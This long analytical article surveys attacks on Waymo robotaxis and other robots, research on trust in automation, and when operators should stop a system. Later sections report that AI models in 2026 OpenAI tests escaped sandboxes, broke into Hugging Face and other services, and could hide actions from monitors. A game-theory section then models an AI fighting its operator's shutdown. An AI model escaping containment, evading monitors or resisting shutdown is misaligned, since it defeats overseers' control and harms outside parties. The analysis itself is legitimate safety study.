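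The near miss was unusual, because almost none of the attacks followed a driving error, according to Ryan Randazzo, the Arizona Republic reporter who covered them, in KGOU's *Why Phoenix Area Residents Are Attacking Waymo's Self-Driving Fleet* (2019). He described a more general unease about the technology. The vans carried cameras and often parked outside people's homes while waiting for instructions, and some residents disliked the thought of robots taking drivers' jobs. Other uneasy residents called the police when they saw a van, as Witte's model would predict for people who think the authorities might help. Randazzo also pointed out that the attacks were themselves dangerous. When a jeep drove at a van, the safety driver had to take over the steering suddenly, which can go wrong.

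Douglas Rushkoff, a media theorist quoted in the same New York Times report as the couple, compared driverless cars to strike-breakers and said that people were "lashing out justifiably". He pointed out that the people riding in the vans were training the system that would replace them. That is a plausible reason for resentment, but Rushkoff was interpreting the attackers' motives as an outsider, and the couple did not mention jobs.

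In a later case, the Associated Press (2020) reported that police had arrested a man on suspicion of deliberately crashing his car into a Waymo van. The company said he had faced charges over similar conduct three months earlier. Authorities described him as a disgruntled former Waymo driver. If they were right, his quarrel was with a former employer. Phoenix New Times suggested that some attackers may have been "just bored".

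The figure of 21 is probably too low. In several cases, safety drivers told police that Waymo preferred not to prosecute, and officers wrote that the company was often unwilling to hand over video. Waymo denied that it was avoiding bad publicity and said the incidents were few for a fleet driving more than 25,000 miles a day in Arizona. Because few cases were prosecuted, the people responsible rarely had to explain their motives in court.

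### Robotaxis in San Francisco and Los Angeles

Once Waymo removed the safety drivers, an attacker could damage an empty car or frighten passengers who could not drive it away. On 10 February 2024, during Lunar New Year celebrations in San Francisco's Chinatown, a crowd surrounded an empty Waymo, broke its windows and set it on fire with fireworks. Firefighters heard that about ten people had taken part, and a video shows others cheering. Mollman (2024), in *Videos show San Francisco crowd destroying Waymo robotaxi*, found it hard to tell whether the crowd was carried away by the celebrations or was hostile to robotaxis.

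People in the city had reasons to be hostile to the cars. The previous October, officials had suspended the licence of Cruise, a rival company, after one of its robotaxis dragged a pedestrian 20 feet and the company failed to tell them enough about it. Before that, a group called Safe Street Rebel had encouraged residents to immobilise robotaxis in protest. The group said the cars blocked buses and emergency vehicles, added to traffic and were a "surveillance nightmare". These complaints are about what the cars do on the road and what companies do with the footage, so they would apply equally if nobody imagined that the cars had minds. No report connects the group to the fire, and its protests did not damage the cars.

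Protesters in Los Angeles damaged at least six Waymos in June 2025, burning some of them completely, during demonstrations against federal immigration raids. The passengers had already got out. Mathews (2025) reported in *At least 6 Waymo autonomous vehicles have been vandalized amid anti-ICE protests* that it was unclear whether anyone had singled the cars out. The raids had nothing to do with driverless cars, and people also wrecked rented electric scooters in the same protests. Since people don't fear that scooters will act on their own, this suggests that the cars may have been attacked because they were in the street and belonged to a company.

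In January 2026, a man attacked a robotaxi carrying Doug Fulop and two other passengers in San Francisco, according to New York Times reporter Griffith. The man crossed in front of the car, doubled back, punched its windows and tried to lift it, shouting that he wanted to kill the passengers for giving money to a robot. The attack lasted about six minutes. Fulop called Waymo's support line, but staff said they would not direct the car away while someone was standing close to it. Bystanders began to cheer the man on, which distracted him, and when he moved far enough away the car drove off. A police report supported Fulop's account.

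The man threatened the passengers over what they had done with their money. That suggests anger about jobs or the company, although he also used the word "robot", which would fit a general loathing of robots. Fulop thought he seemed extremely angry and did not seem drunk or on drugs. Waymo's cars stop when a person is close by, so anyone who relies on that can stand in front of one safely. A man who believed the car might decide to run him over would have been taking an enormous risk. Angry people do underestimate risks, as Lerner and Keltner found, but staying within reach of a machine for six minutes is odd behaviour for someone who is afraid of it.

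Other people have used the same feature of the cars for harassment or possibly robbery. Griffith reports that two men stood in front of a Waymo in 2024 to harass the woman inside, and that five men on electric bikes surrounded another Waymo in Los Angeles, banged on the windows and demanded that the passenger open up. The passenger thought they were thieves. These attackers knew what the car would do and took advantage of it, unlike the people faced with unpredictable gadgets in the study by Waytz and colleagues.

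### What researchers have found about robot abuse

Studies of people who mistreat robots show motives more clearly, because researchers can watch many incidents and ask questions afterwards. *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots* (Brščić, Kidokoro and colleagues, 2015) reports that children in a Japanese shopping centre repeatedly blocked a robot's way and insulted it, and that some kicked or punched it. The researchers built a statistical model of when abuse was likely and programmed the robot to leave before it started, which reduced the abuse in trials at the shopping centre.

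A related team then interviewed 23 children aged five to nine who had physically abused a robot in a shopping centre, and asked them why they did it. The interviews took place over 13 days and are reported in *Why do children abuse robots?* (Nomura, Kanda and colleagues, 2016). Most of the children had been curious about how the robot would react or had enjoyed abusing it, and most considered it human-like. About half believed that it could perceive what they were doing to it. So these children saw something like a mind in the robot, but that made it more interesting to torment. A child who kicks a robot to see what it will do is behaving a little like Dr Gall with Radius, and neither is acting out of panic.

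In adults, the relation between seeing a mind in a robot and abusing it may be reversed. In *Mindless Robots Get Bullied*, Keijsers and Bartneck (2018) measured how aggressively participants replied to a virtual robot, varying how human-like it was and whether participants had first been made to feel powerful. People who attributed less of a mind to the robot generally replied more aggressively, much as people find it easier to mistreat someone they regard as less than human. If fear of a scheming machine were the main cause of abuse, people who saw more of a mind in the robot should have been more aggressive.

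The result does not rule out fear as a cause of aggression, because mind perception covers both agency and experience. Believing that a robot can suffer probably restrains people, while believing that it can plan might provoke them. An overall measure of mind perception combines the two, so the first effect could mask the second. Insulting a virtual robot also carries no risk, so it is weak evidence of what someone would do when a heavy vehicle is coming down the road. An experiment to test the role of fear would have to vary agency and experience separately, as the Corion experiments did, and then measure aggression.

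Abuse of chatbots is consistent with the idea that people misbehave when they expect no consequences. Discover describes a 2008 study of Jabberwacky, an early online chatbot, in which researchers read all 716 conversations from one day in November 2004. About 10% of the interactions contained insults or offensive language, and another 11% were sexually explicit. The researchers concluded that users were breaking social norms because it seemed harmless to do so with a program that had no memory or reasoning. The same article describes people who perform for an online audience by ordering food from a delivery robot, kicking the robot when it arrives and posting the video.

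*Human-machine social systems* (Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues, 2024), a review of research on groups of people and machines, reports that small groups are more likely than single people to compete with robots and bully them, based on an earlier review of robots in teams. This fits with people attacking robots for fun or to show off, and it matches the crowd in Chinatown and the bystanders who cheered Fulop's attacker. Fear could still play a part, because company makes people braver, and a group might attack something that each member would have avoided alone.

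According to the review, people also tend to feel less anger towards machines than towards other people, although they judge machines more harshly for mistakes that cause harm. A likely source of real rage at a machine is therefore a company or person behind it. In a 2022 study of 659 high school students, summarised in Discover, those who felt that AI was hostile or had negative intentions distrusted it more. The study used a questionnaire, so it does not show that any of the students would have attacked a machine.

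### The attacks on people in April 2026

In April 2026, violence over AI reached people who had made or supported the technology. At about 4 a.m. on 10 April, a man threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The firebomb set fire to a gate and injured nobody. Less than an hour later, according to the authorities, the same man went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down.

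Police arrested a 20-year-old from Texas. *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2026) summarises the federal complaint, which alleges that he travelled to the city to kill Altman. He was allegedly carrying a document that argued against AI, called for killing AI companies' chief executives and investors, and asked others to join him. It ended with a letter telling Altman that if he survived, he should take it as a sign to redeem himself. California has charged the man with attempting to murder Altman and a security guard, and he pleaded not guilty in May.

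Fear of AI is plainer in this case than in any of the attacks on cars. According to court documents quoted in Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026), the accused man wrote about "our impending extinction". Someone who believes that would see no safe place to retreat to. They also can't reach the machine itself, as Rucker's objection to the shotgun in *Neuromancer* implies, but they can find a chief executive's home. If the allegations are true, the attacker, like Gibson's Turing police, used force on the people he could reach.

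Even in this case, the fear may not have been of an AI pursuing its own goals, since someone can also expect extinction because people will use AI to build weapons. The call to kill investors as well as executives implies that people are choosing to create the danger and could be frightened into stopping. The federal prosecutor said he would treat the case as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed an attempt to change public policy or coerce officials.

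The man's public defender instead blamed a mental health crisis and said that he had been advocating peaceful measures against the dangers of AI (Newsday, 2026). *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (Rodríguez, 2026) reports that by July she was describing his condition at the time as acute psychosis. His lawyer told the court that he had started seeing a psychiatrist in February, while prosecutors complained to the judge that the defence had blacked out most of a doctor's report (Courthouse News). Fear of AI and mental illness are compatible explanations, since a person in a psychotic state may build delusions out of fears that are already in circulation. But if he was ill, the case is a poor guide to how fear of AI affects people in general.

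AI executives had helped to spread those fears. Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* recalls that Altman once described the bad outcome of AI as "lights-out for all of us". The article argues that executives told the public their product might end the world while also presenting it as inevitable. In Witte's terms, that message raises the perceived threat and lowers efficacy, the combination most likely to make people manage their fear instead of the danger. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, responded to the attack by saying that some of the talk about AI was irresponsible and that the industry had to explain AI's benefits better. That would lower the perceived threat but give people who still believed in it nothing to do about it. Altman conceded after the attack that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified" (SFist, 2026).

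Campaign groups give worried people something lawful to do. The man charged in the attack on Sam Altman's home had joined the online forum of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI, about two years earlier. PauseAI said in a statement quoted in Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026) that he had no role in the group and had posted about 34 messages, none of them an explicit call to violence. It condemned the attack, as did the Future of Life Institute, which also warns that AI could cause human extinction. Many people have heard such warnings and hardly any have turned violent, so belief in the danger cannot be enough to cause violence.

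Two other shootings that month are harder to interpret. Two days after the firebomb, police arrested a man and a woman suspected of firing a gun near Altman's home, and later released them. No motive has emerged. The week before, someone had fired 13 bullets into the home of Ron Gibson, a city councillor in Indianapolis who had supported a new data centre, and left a note reading "No Data Centers". The Week's *AI* places the shooting amid local opposition to data centres over water use and electricity bills. The note is a political demand to an official with a vote, and a resident could make the same demand about a warehouse or a power station. It doesn't mention what an AI system might want.

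### Fear compared with the other explanations

The table lists each attacker's target and best-supported motive. The last column covers only fear of a machine's own aims, so an attacker who feared accidents can still be marked "none reported".

| Case | Target of the force | Best-supported motive | Sign that the attacker feared a machine's aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revolver in Chandler, 2018 | Van and its safety driver | Hatred of the cars, fear of accidents | None reported |
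| Couple in Chandler, 2018 | Vans with drivers aboard | Near miss with their son, lack of consent, amusement | None reported |
| Former Waymo driver, 2020 | Van | Grievance against the company | None reported |
| Fire in San Francisco, 2024 | Empty car | Unclear: celebration or hostility | None reported |
| Los Angeles protests, 2025 | Empty cars and scooters | Political protest about immigration raids | None reported |
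| Fulop's robotaxi, 2026 | Car and passengers | Anger at people who pay a robot | Weak |
| Children and robots in Japan | Robot | Curiosity and enjoyment | None, though many saw it as human-like |
| Altman's home, 2026 | Chief executive and company | Fear of extinction, possibly with psychosis | Possible |
| Gibson's home, 2026 | Councillor | Opposition to data centres | None reported |

Anger at companies explains more of these cases than any other motive. It accounts for the complaint about consent in Chandler and the former driver's alleged attack, and it may have contributed to both San Francisco cases. There is little direct evidence here that job loss was a motive, because none of the attackers is on record as saying that a machine had taken or would take their job. Fulop's attacker came closest. Commentators nevertheless favour this explanation, and people have attacked machines that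 threatened their work since the early 1800s. Play is the best-documented motive, but mainly among children and in low-risk encounters.

Fear of accidents is a well-supported explanation for the two Chandler cases, where people complained that a van might hit someone by mistake. Nobody there complained that a van had disregarded an order, as the robots in the experiment by Złotowski and colleagues supposedly could. The attack on Altman's home is the only case where there is good reason to think that fear of what AI itself might do was part of the cause, and the alleged attacker targeted people rather than machines.

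If a police report doesn't mention a motive, that is weak evidence that the motive was absent, because officers ask what happened and seldom ask whether a suspect thinks the machine has intentions. The records also leave out most frightened people. If appraisal theory is right, those who most fear a machine's intentions will cross the road, decline the ride or move away, and none of that produces a police report. Records of attacks will therefore underrepresent frightened people relative to angry and playful ones. They can show that fear of machine agency rarely leads to violence, but not that the fear is rare.

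None of the attackers was operating the machine at the time. The two theories suggest that operators would seldom need to attack one, because they can stop a system that frightens them or replace one that angers them. Force would make sense only if the controls had failed and the operator could not get away. Waymo, the operator in these cases, did withdraw vehicles, but in response to people rather than to the vehicles themselves. The threats changed where it was willing to send its vehicles without affecting what the vehicles would do. After a drunk man stood in front of its vans in Chandler, an employee told police that the company would rather stop sending vehicles to the area. In June 2025, Waymo removed its cars from downtown Los Angeles during the protests.

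## How operators decide to stop, override or keep using a system

Unlike the people who attacked Waymo's vans, an operator can switch a system off. She can also override it by changing or ignoring one of its outputs, or leave it running. Any of these choices can be a mistake, and whether she chooses well depends partly on how closely her trust matches what the system can do. Engineers were studying this in cockpits and factories long before chatbots were common.

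### Trust that matches the system

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished between misuse, disuse and abuse of automation. Misuse is relying on it too much, so that nobody monitors it properly. Disuse is neglecting it or switching it off when it would have done better than the alternative. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a task without considering the people who supervise it, who must do whatever the machine doesn't. Parasuraman and Riley describe false alarms as a common cause of disuse. Designers often set an alarm's sensitivity without accounting for how rare the danger is, so most of its warnings are false.

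*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed. Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's real capabilities. A doctor who knows that a scanner misses half of all tumours, and relies on it accordingly, has calibrated trust in a poor scanner. Overtrust exceeds what the system can do. Lee and See use "distrust" to mean underrating a system's abilities, but an operator who suspects a system of having its own aims may rate its abilities very highly and worry more because of it.

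Operators have done damage both by trusting automation too much and by rejecting it. Lee and See describe pilots who trusted an autopilot so much that they failed to take over as it crashed their Airbus A320. After the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

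An operator's trust can be about right overall and still be too coarse to help her. Lee and See use "resolution" to mean how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. If a supervisor trusts two AI models almost equally, although one fails ten times as often, her trust has poor resolution. Functional specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to particular parts of a system. If a pilot distrusts one fuel gauge but not the rest of the aircraft, his trust has high functional specificity.

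Lee and See also separate trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. An operator who switches a system off or leaves it off may still trust it. They may have no time to set it up, or using it may take more effort than it saves.

### What people who work with robots fear

Researchers asked 391 employees who had used robots at work what fears they had about working with physical robots. Nearly all the employees were in Britain, the United States or Canada, and they answered in their own words. Sixty-five said they had no fears. The others most often mentioned losing their jobs or seeing them change (165 mentions), followed by unreliable robots (94) and safety, including privacy and data security (61).

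Only 31 mentions concerned a robot takeover, and some of those meant robots taking over the job market, so fewer than one in twelve of these employees wrote about machines turning on people. Concern about an uprising was far more common in the British survey by Cave and colleagues, but that survey described the danger to its respondents, while these employees had to think of it themselves. The question was also worded as if they had fears, so it may have prompted some of them to come up with one.

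Some fears about reliability came from experience. One employee had found that even a simple robot floor cleaner kept failing. Others worried that a robot would make mistakes that nobody would notice, in effect a fear that they or their colleagues would trust it too much. The researchers did not ask whether anyone had switched a robot off, and many of these employees may have had no authority to do so.

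### Losing confidence after a visible mistake

People who have good reason to worry about a system's mistakes can still be wrong to reject it. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five experiments in which people earned money for accurate forecasts. In three, participants read business school applications and predicted how well the students later did. In the other two, they predicted how American states ranked by number of airline passengers. Participants chose whether their pay would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's (their own in most of the experiments, somebody else's in one). Before choosing, some participants saw how well the model's forecasts had turned out, some saw how well the person's had, and others saw both or neither.

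Human forecasters made more error than the model in every experiment, 15–29% more when predicting students' success and 90–97% more when ranking states. But in all four experiments that varied what people saw, those who had watched the model forecast were less likely to bet on it than those who had not. Across the five experiments, 741 people saw both the model's and the human's forecasts, and 83% of them saw the model do better. Even these people were less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it work, although in one experiment the difference could have been due to chance.

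Seeing mistakes lowered participants' confidence in the model more than their confidence in human forecasters. In the first experiment, participants who had seen no forecasts rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 out of 5 on average, while those who had seen only the model's forecasts rated it at 2.49. Seeing their own forecasts go wrong lowered participants' confidence in themselves only from 2.70 to 2.47, which was not a statistically reliable drop.

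High expectations may have made people less willing to use the model after seeing it perform. In the largest experiment, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to place about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, and it placed 6. They expected a human to place about 17, and the human placed about 2. The model fell further short of expectations, but disappointment cannot fully explain people's choices. Among those who thought the model was more likely than they were to make perfect forecasts, 63% chose it if they had not seen it perform and 55% if they had. Participants also thought that humans were better at learning from mistakes. That was reasonable for a fixed formula, but it applies less well to an AI system that its developer regularly retrains.

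Nobody had any reason to fear the aims of a formula for predicting students' success, so disuse can happen without such fear. Operators are particularly exposed to the causes of disuse because they see so many of their system's errors.

People are not generally hostile to algorithms. In six experiments, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that ordinary people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. This is compatible with the earlier results, because most participants in the 2015 experiments chose the model when they knew nothing about its performance. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, trace the aversion to several causes, including a desire for agency, and add that some people prefer human judgement without clear evidence of whether people or algorithms perform better.

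### The effect of a little control

Letting people override a system might make them more willing to use it if they want to keep some say over the decision. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), 288 people predicted high school students' percentile ranks on a maths test. The researchers told them they could use a model that was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. The share was 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% when they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts.

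People were more likely to use a model if they could adjust its forecasts, but the size of the adjustment allowed hardly mattered. In a second experiment with 816 people, 47% of those who could not adjust the model chose to use it, compared with 71% of those who could move its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, 71% of those limited to 5, and 68% of those limited to 2. Participants who could make adjustments also forecast more accurately on average, because more of them used the model. Most did not adjust forecasts as much as they were allowed to. Those allowed to move a forecast by up to 2 percentiles moved it by 1.3 on average.

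An adjustment of 2 percentiles can do little to correct a model that is typically off by 17.5 percentiles. People seem to have wanted some influence over the result, even if it was too small to fix the errors that worried them. A limited power to override could keep an operator using a good system, but it might also make her comfortable with a bad one. A supervisor who approves each action of an AI agent, but has no time to check any of them, may feel in control without being able to prevent much. The forecasting experiments did not test whether limited control makes people accept a bad system, since their model was always the better choice.

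### Following a robot that has already failed

Paul Robinette, then a doctoral student at Georgia Tech, expected people to abandon a robot guide that had proved unreliable. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the experiment. A hidden researcher controlled a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" as it led volunteers to a conference room. For some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and drove in circles. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot directed them to an exit at the back of the building rather than to the marked doorway they had come in through.

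All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, although half had watched it perform badly a few minutes earlier. When the team tried other kinds of failure with more volunteers, people followed the robot even after an experimenter had told them it was broken. They began to question it only when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency, and some still followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

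The same group had found the opposite in simulations without a realistic emergency. *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2016) reports that a single mistake had caused a large loss of trust in the group's earlier experiments, and tests whether a robot could regain it by apologising or promising to do better. The researchers suspect that people in the smoke came to see the robot as an authority figure and were more inclined to obey it under time pressure.

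The volunteers may have followed the robot for less worrying reasons. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, they may have guessed that they were in no real danger, wanted to be polite, or believed that the experiment required it. If they knew the fire was fake, they risked nothing by following a bad guide, and the experiment is weak evidence of what people would do in a real fire.

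Still, the volunteers had a good and easy alternative, because they knew the way they had come in. The forecasters in the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues rejected a machine that was better than they were, while these volunteers obeyed one that was probably worse. The forecasters had time to compare the options and had money at stake. An operator who has to decide in seconds may be more likely to follow a failing system than to switch off a good one.

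### When stopping is the right decision

An operator with calibrated trust knows roughly how likely a system is to fail. To decide whether to stop it, she also has to compare how bad a failure would be with how bad stopping would be. Let p be the probability of serious harm if the system keeps running, H the severity of that harm, and S the severity of the losses from stopping, measured on the same scale. She should stop the system when p × H is greater than S, or equivalently when p is greater than S ÷ H. S includes lost work and any harm caused by doing without the system. For example, a hospital that switches off its diagnostic software may diagnose some patients later.

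The rule assumes that stopping the system prevents the harm. If stopping would prevent only half the harm, the operator should wait until the danger is twice as likely. The rule also assumes that the operator has a working stop function, which some laws require, and that the system has no incentive to interfere with it.

If an AI system performs 10,000 runs and 10 are dangerous, an alarm that catches 90% of dangerous runs will sound for 9 of them. If it also sounds for 1% of the 9,990 safe runs, it adds about 100 false alarms. The operator then hears about 109 alarms, of which 9 are real, so each alarm means an 8.3% chance of danger. If missing a dangerous run does 50 times as much harm as a stop, she should stop the system whenever the chance of danger is above 1 ÷ 50, or 2%. She should therefore stop it every time the alarm sounds, even though 11 alarms in 12 are false.

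When the alarm is silent, the chance of danger is about 0.01%, because only one of the roughly 9,900 runs without an alarm is dangerous. An operator who stops the system anyway acts as if the chance were at least 2%, about 200 times the actual figure.

The table compares the total losses under several policies, counting each stop as 1 and each missed danger as 50. One policy uses an alarm that sounds less often, catching only 60% of dangerous runs but giving false alarms in just 0.1% of safe ones.

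| Policy | Stops | Dangerous runs missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never stop | 0 | 10 | 500 |
| Stop at every alarm | 109 | 1 | 159 |
| Stop at a random half of the alarms | 54 | 5.5 | 329 |
| Stop at every alarm from the quieter detector | 16 | 4 | 216 |
| Stop every run | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |

More than a third of the less sensitive alarm's warnings are correct, and it would probably annoy operators less, but it gives worse results overall because it misses more dangers. It becomes the better choice once operators lose patience with the more sensitive alarm and ignore half of its warnings. A designer who expects the disuse that Parasuraman and Riley describe might therefore be right to accept a less sensitive alarm.

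An operator who stops without an alarm may have judged the likelihood of danger correctly but think the harm would be far more than 50 times as bad as a stop. In this example, stopping while the alarm is silent would be right if a missed danger were more than about 9,900 times as bad as a stop. A frightened operator and a calm one could agree about how likely an accident is and disagree about how bad it would be, so anyone trying to settle their argument should ask them about both.

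The rule is hardest to apply to the most extreme fears. Someone who thinks an AI system could kill everyone sets H so high that even a tiny p would justify stopping. The decision then depends on whether p is one in a thousand or one in a trillion, and nobody can measure that by counting past runs. People can use the rule to see that they disagree about p, but not to resolve the disagreement.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

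In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had to decide whether to stop training its AI models, after some of them caused harm outside the company. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July, during internal cybersecurity tests, several models got around the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models were running with reduced safeguards, and OpenAI said their actions did not match the goals of the tasks it gave them.

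Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports, based on OpenAI's own technical report, that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI also failed to notice the break-in at Hugging Face while it was happening, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

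A model that breaks out of its test environment is much stronger evidence of danger than an alarm that is wrong 11 times in 12. Unless stopping the tests would have been extraordinarily expensive, the rule favoured stopping them before July. But hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were, and judging the staff fairly would require knowing how many similar signs had proved harmless. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Much of what the public knows about the earlier weeks therefore depends on OpenAI's account of its own failings.

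When OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July, it said it was reviewing it with outside advisers, overseen by its Safety and Security Committee. On 18 August it announced that it had paused some training for two weeks. The pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, for its latest models intended for release. Smaller training runs, other research and work on products for customers continued. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the models had broken into four services besides Hugging Face.

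During the two weeks, OpenAI strengthened its research environments, had people try to break into them, and expanded its monitoring. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. In a statement quoted in Note's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, the company said it would first use smaller runs to assess the models' behaviour, check its safeguards and "establish more evidence of alignment", meaning evidence that the models pursue the goals their developers intend.

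In September, despite the new safeguards, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again. This pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape its restricted environments, and some reached the live internet. It then fixed the weaknesses they had found, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed training on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI also barred internet access.

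OpenAI said that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding their activity from its monitors. This does not rule out that an agent could escape with more effort, or escape and be noticed. On 22 October, METR and Redwood said that an earlier pilot review had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. By then OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity linked to its agents.

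The pauses look much more like precaution based on evidence than like fear. Each followed something models had done. OpenAI stopped the training it thought risky and let other work continue, whereas a company in a panic would probably have stopped more. It also set out what it would check or repair before resuming. Some staff may still have been afraid, but frightened people can make careful decisions.

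OpenAI has not published the figures needed to apply the stopping rule exactly. But if another break-in would do 50 times as much harm as a two-week delay, a pause that prevented even a 2% chance of a break-in would make sense. After the July attack and the earlier escapes, 2% would have been a very low estimate, and in September, weeks after OpenAI had announced new safeguards, another model reached the internet. The pauses would be overreactions only if a break-in did fairly little harm or a delay did a great deal.

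Concern for its reputation may also have influenced OpenAI. A company whose models have publicly broken into other businesses has to reassure customers and governments, and a pause does that whether or not it makes the models safer. The work done during the pauses suggests that reassurance wasn't their only purpose. Even so, OpenAI itself decided when its safeguards were good enough to resume. Its more serious error was its earlier overtrust, when it kept the tests running despite the warnings.

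### The Facebook chatbots

Facebook researchers taught chatbots to bargain with each other over items such as books, hats and balls. The training rewarded good deals but not proper English, and the bots drifted into repetitive phrases that made little sense to people. The researchers wanted bots that could negotiate with humans, so they changed the training to keep the language closer to English. They described the drift as a technical problem in a June 2017 paper, weeks before news sites ran alarming stories that Facebook had shut down two chatbots in a panic because they had invented a secret language.

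Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, called the coverage irresponsible clickbait. He said changing the settings of an experiment is not the same as shutting down an AI. If it were, he said, every researcher who ends a job on a computer would be shutting down an AI.

The stopping rule supports his view. Researchers lose almost nothing by ending a small experiment that no longer produces useful results, so they had a good reason to change the experiment even if they saw no danger. OpenAI's pauses are better evidence that a developer took a danger seriously, because the company gave up weeks of training on its most advanced models.

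## Why mutual fear can make striking first look rational

The rule for stopping a system when p × H exceeds S requires the operator to estimate the chance of harm, p, before she acts. This works for a faulty scanner, whose failure rate doesn't depend on her plans, but less well for a system that can anticipate a shutdown and has aims that a shutdown would frustrate. The chance that such a system does harm may depend on what it expects her to do, in which case her best choice depends on what she thinks it expects. Theorists of war studied this problem long before anyone applied it to AI.

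### Schelling's burglar and Jervis's security dilemma

Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked on nuclear strategy, gave an example in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A householder hears a noise at night, takes a gun downstairs and meets a burglar who is also armed. Both would be content for the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may suspect that the householder is about to shoot, and shoot first. The householder may shoot because he thinks the burglar suspects him. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. He asked whether a temptation to strike first, too weak to cause an attack by itself, could grow as each side worried about the other's fear of attack.

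The two men are in danger even if neither wants the other dead, because whoever shoots first has the advantage and neither can prove that he won't shoot. An operator with a shutdown command is in the householder's position only if her system could do something to stop her.

The political scientist Robert Jervis extended the idea from sudden attacks to ordinary preparations in "Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma" (1978). In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make its neighbours less safe. Jervis argued that the danger depends on whether attacking is easier than defending, and on whether states can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Unlike a city wall, which can't be used to invade, an army that can hold a border can usually cross it too. The table shows the four combinations.

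| | Defensive steps look different from offensive ones | Defensive and offensive steps look the same |
|---|---|---|
| Attack has the advantage | Aggression is possible, but peaceful states can recognise each other | Most dangerous: even peaceful states have reason to strike early |
| Defence has the advantage | Safest | States alarm each other but can afford to wait |

How much an AI system would gain by attacking first depends partly on where it runs. If every copy is on the operator's machines, one command can end it permanently, so a system with aims to protect would have to act before that command came. A system with copies elsewhere could survive a shutdown and would have less reason to hurry, but the operator would have lost much of her control over it. The operator can reduce the advantage of a surprise attack by limiting what the system could damage, so she can wait for evidence.

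A defensive shutdown power is hard to tell from an offensive one. The command an operator installs as a precaution may be the same one she would use to get rid of the system. Similarly, a system that copied itself only to survive would look to her the same as one preparing to escape. She could make her intentions clearer by publishing the conditions under which she will stop the system and by saving its state so that she can restart it. This would help only if the system could understand the conditions and had reason to believe she would keep to them.

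### A game with two stable outcomes

Game theorists represent such situations with payoffs, numbers that score how good each outcome is for each side. In the invented example below, the operator's payoff is listed first. The AI's payoff measures how well the outcome serves its aims, which requires only that the AI act as if it had aims, whether or not it feels anything.

| | AI cooperates | AI fights |
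|---|---|---|
| Operator trusts | 10, 6 | −100, 4 |
| Operator pre-empts | 0, 0 | −20, 2 |

If the operator trusts the AI, the AI does better by cooperating (6) than by fighting (4). If the AI cooperates, the operator does better by trusting it (10) than by pre-empting (0). Mutual trust is therefore a Nash equilibrium, since neither side can gain by changing its choice alone. Mutual attack is also an equilibrium. An AI that expects the operator to pre-empt gets 2 from fighting and 0 from giving in, and an operator who expects a fight loses 20 by pre-empting but 100 by trusting. This is an assurance game, in which each side does best by matching what it expects the other to do.

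Suppose the operator thinks the AI will fight with probability q. On average, trusting the AI is worth 10(1 − q) − 100q to the operator and pre-empting is worth −20q, so pre-empting is better once q is above 1/9, or about 11%. The AI's threshold is higher. If it thinks the operator will pre-empt with probability r, cooperating is worth 6(1 − r) and fighting is worth 4(1 − r) + 2r, so fighting is better only when r is above 1/2.

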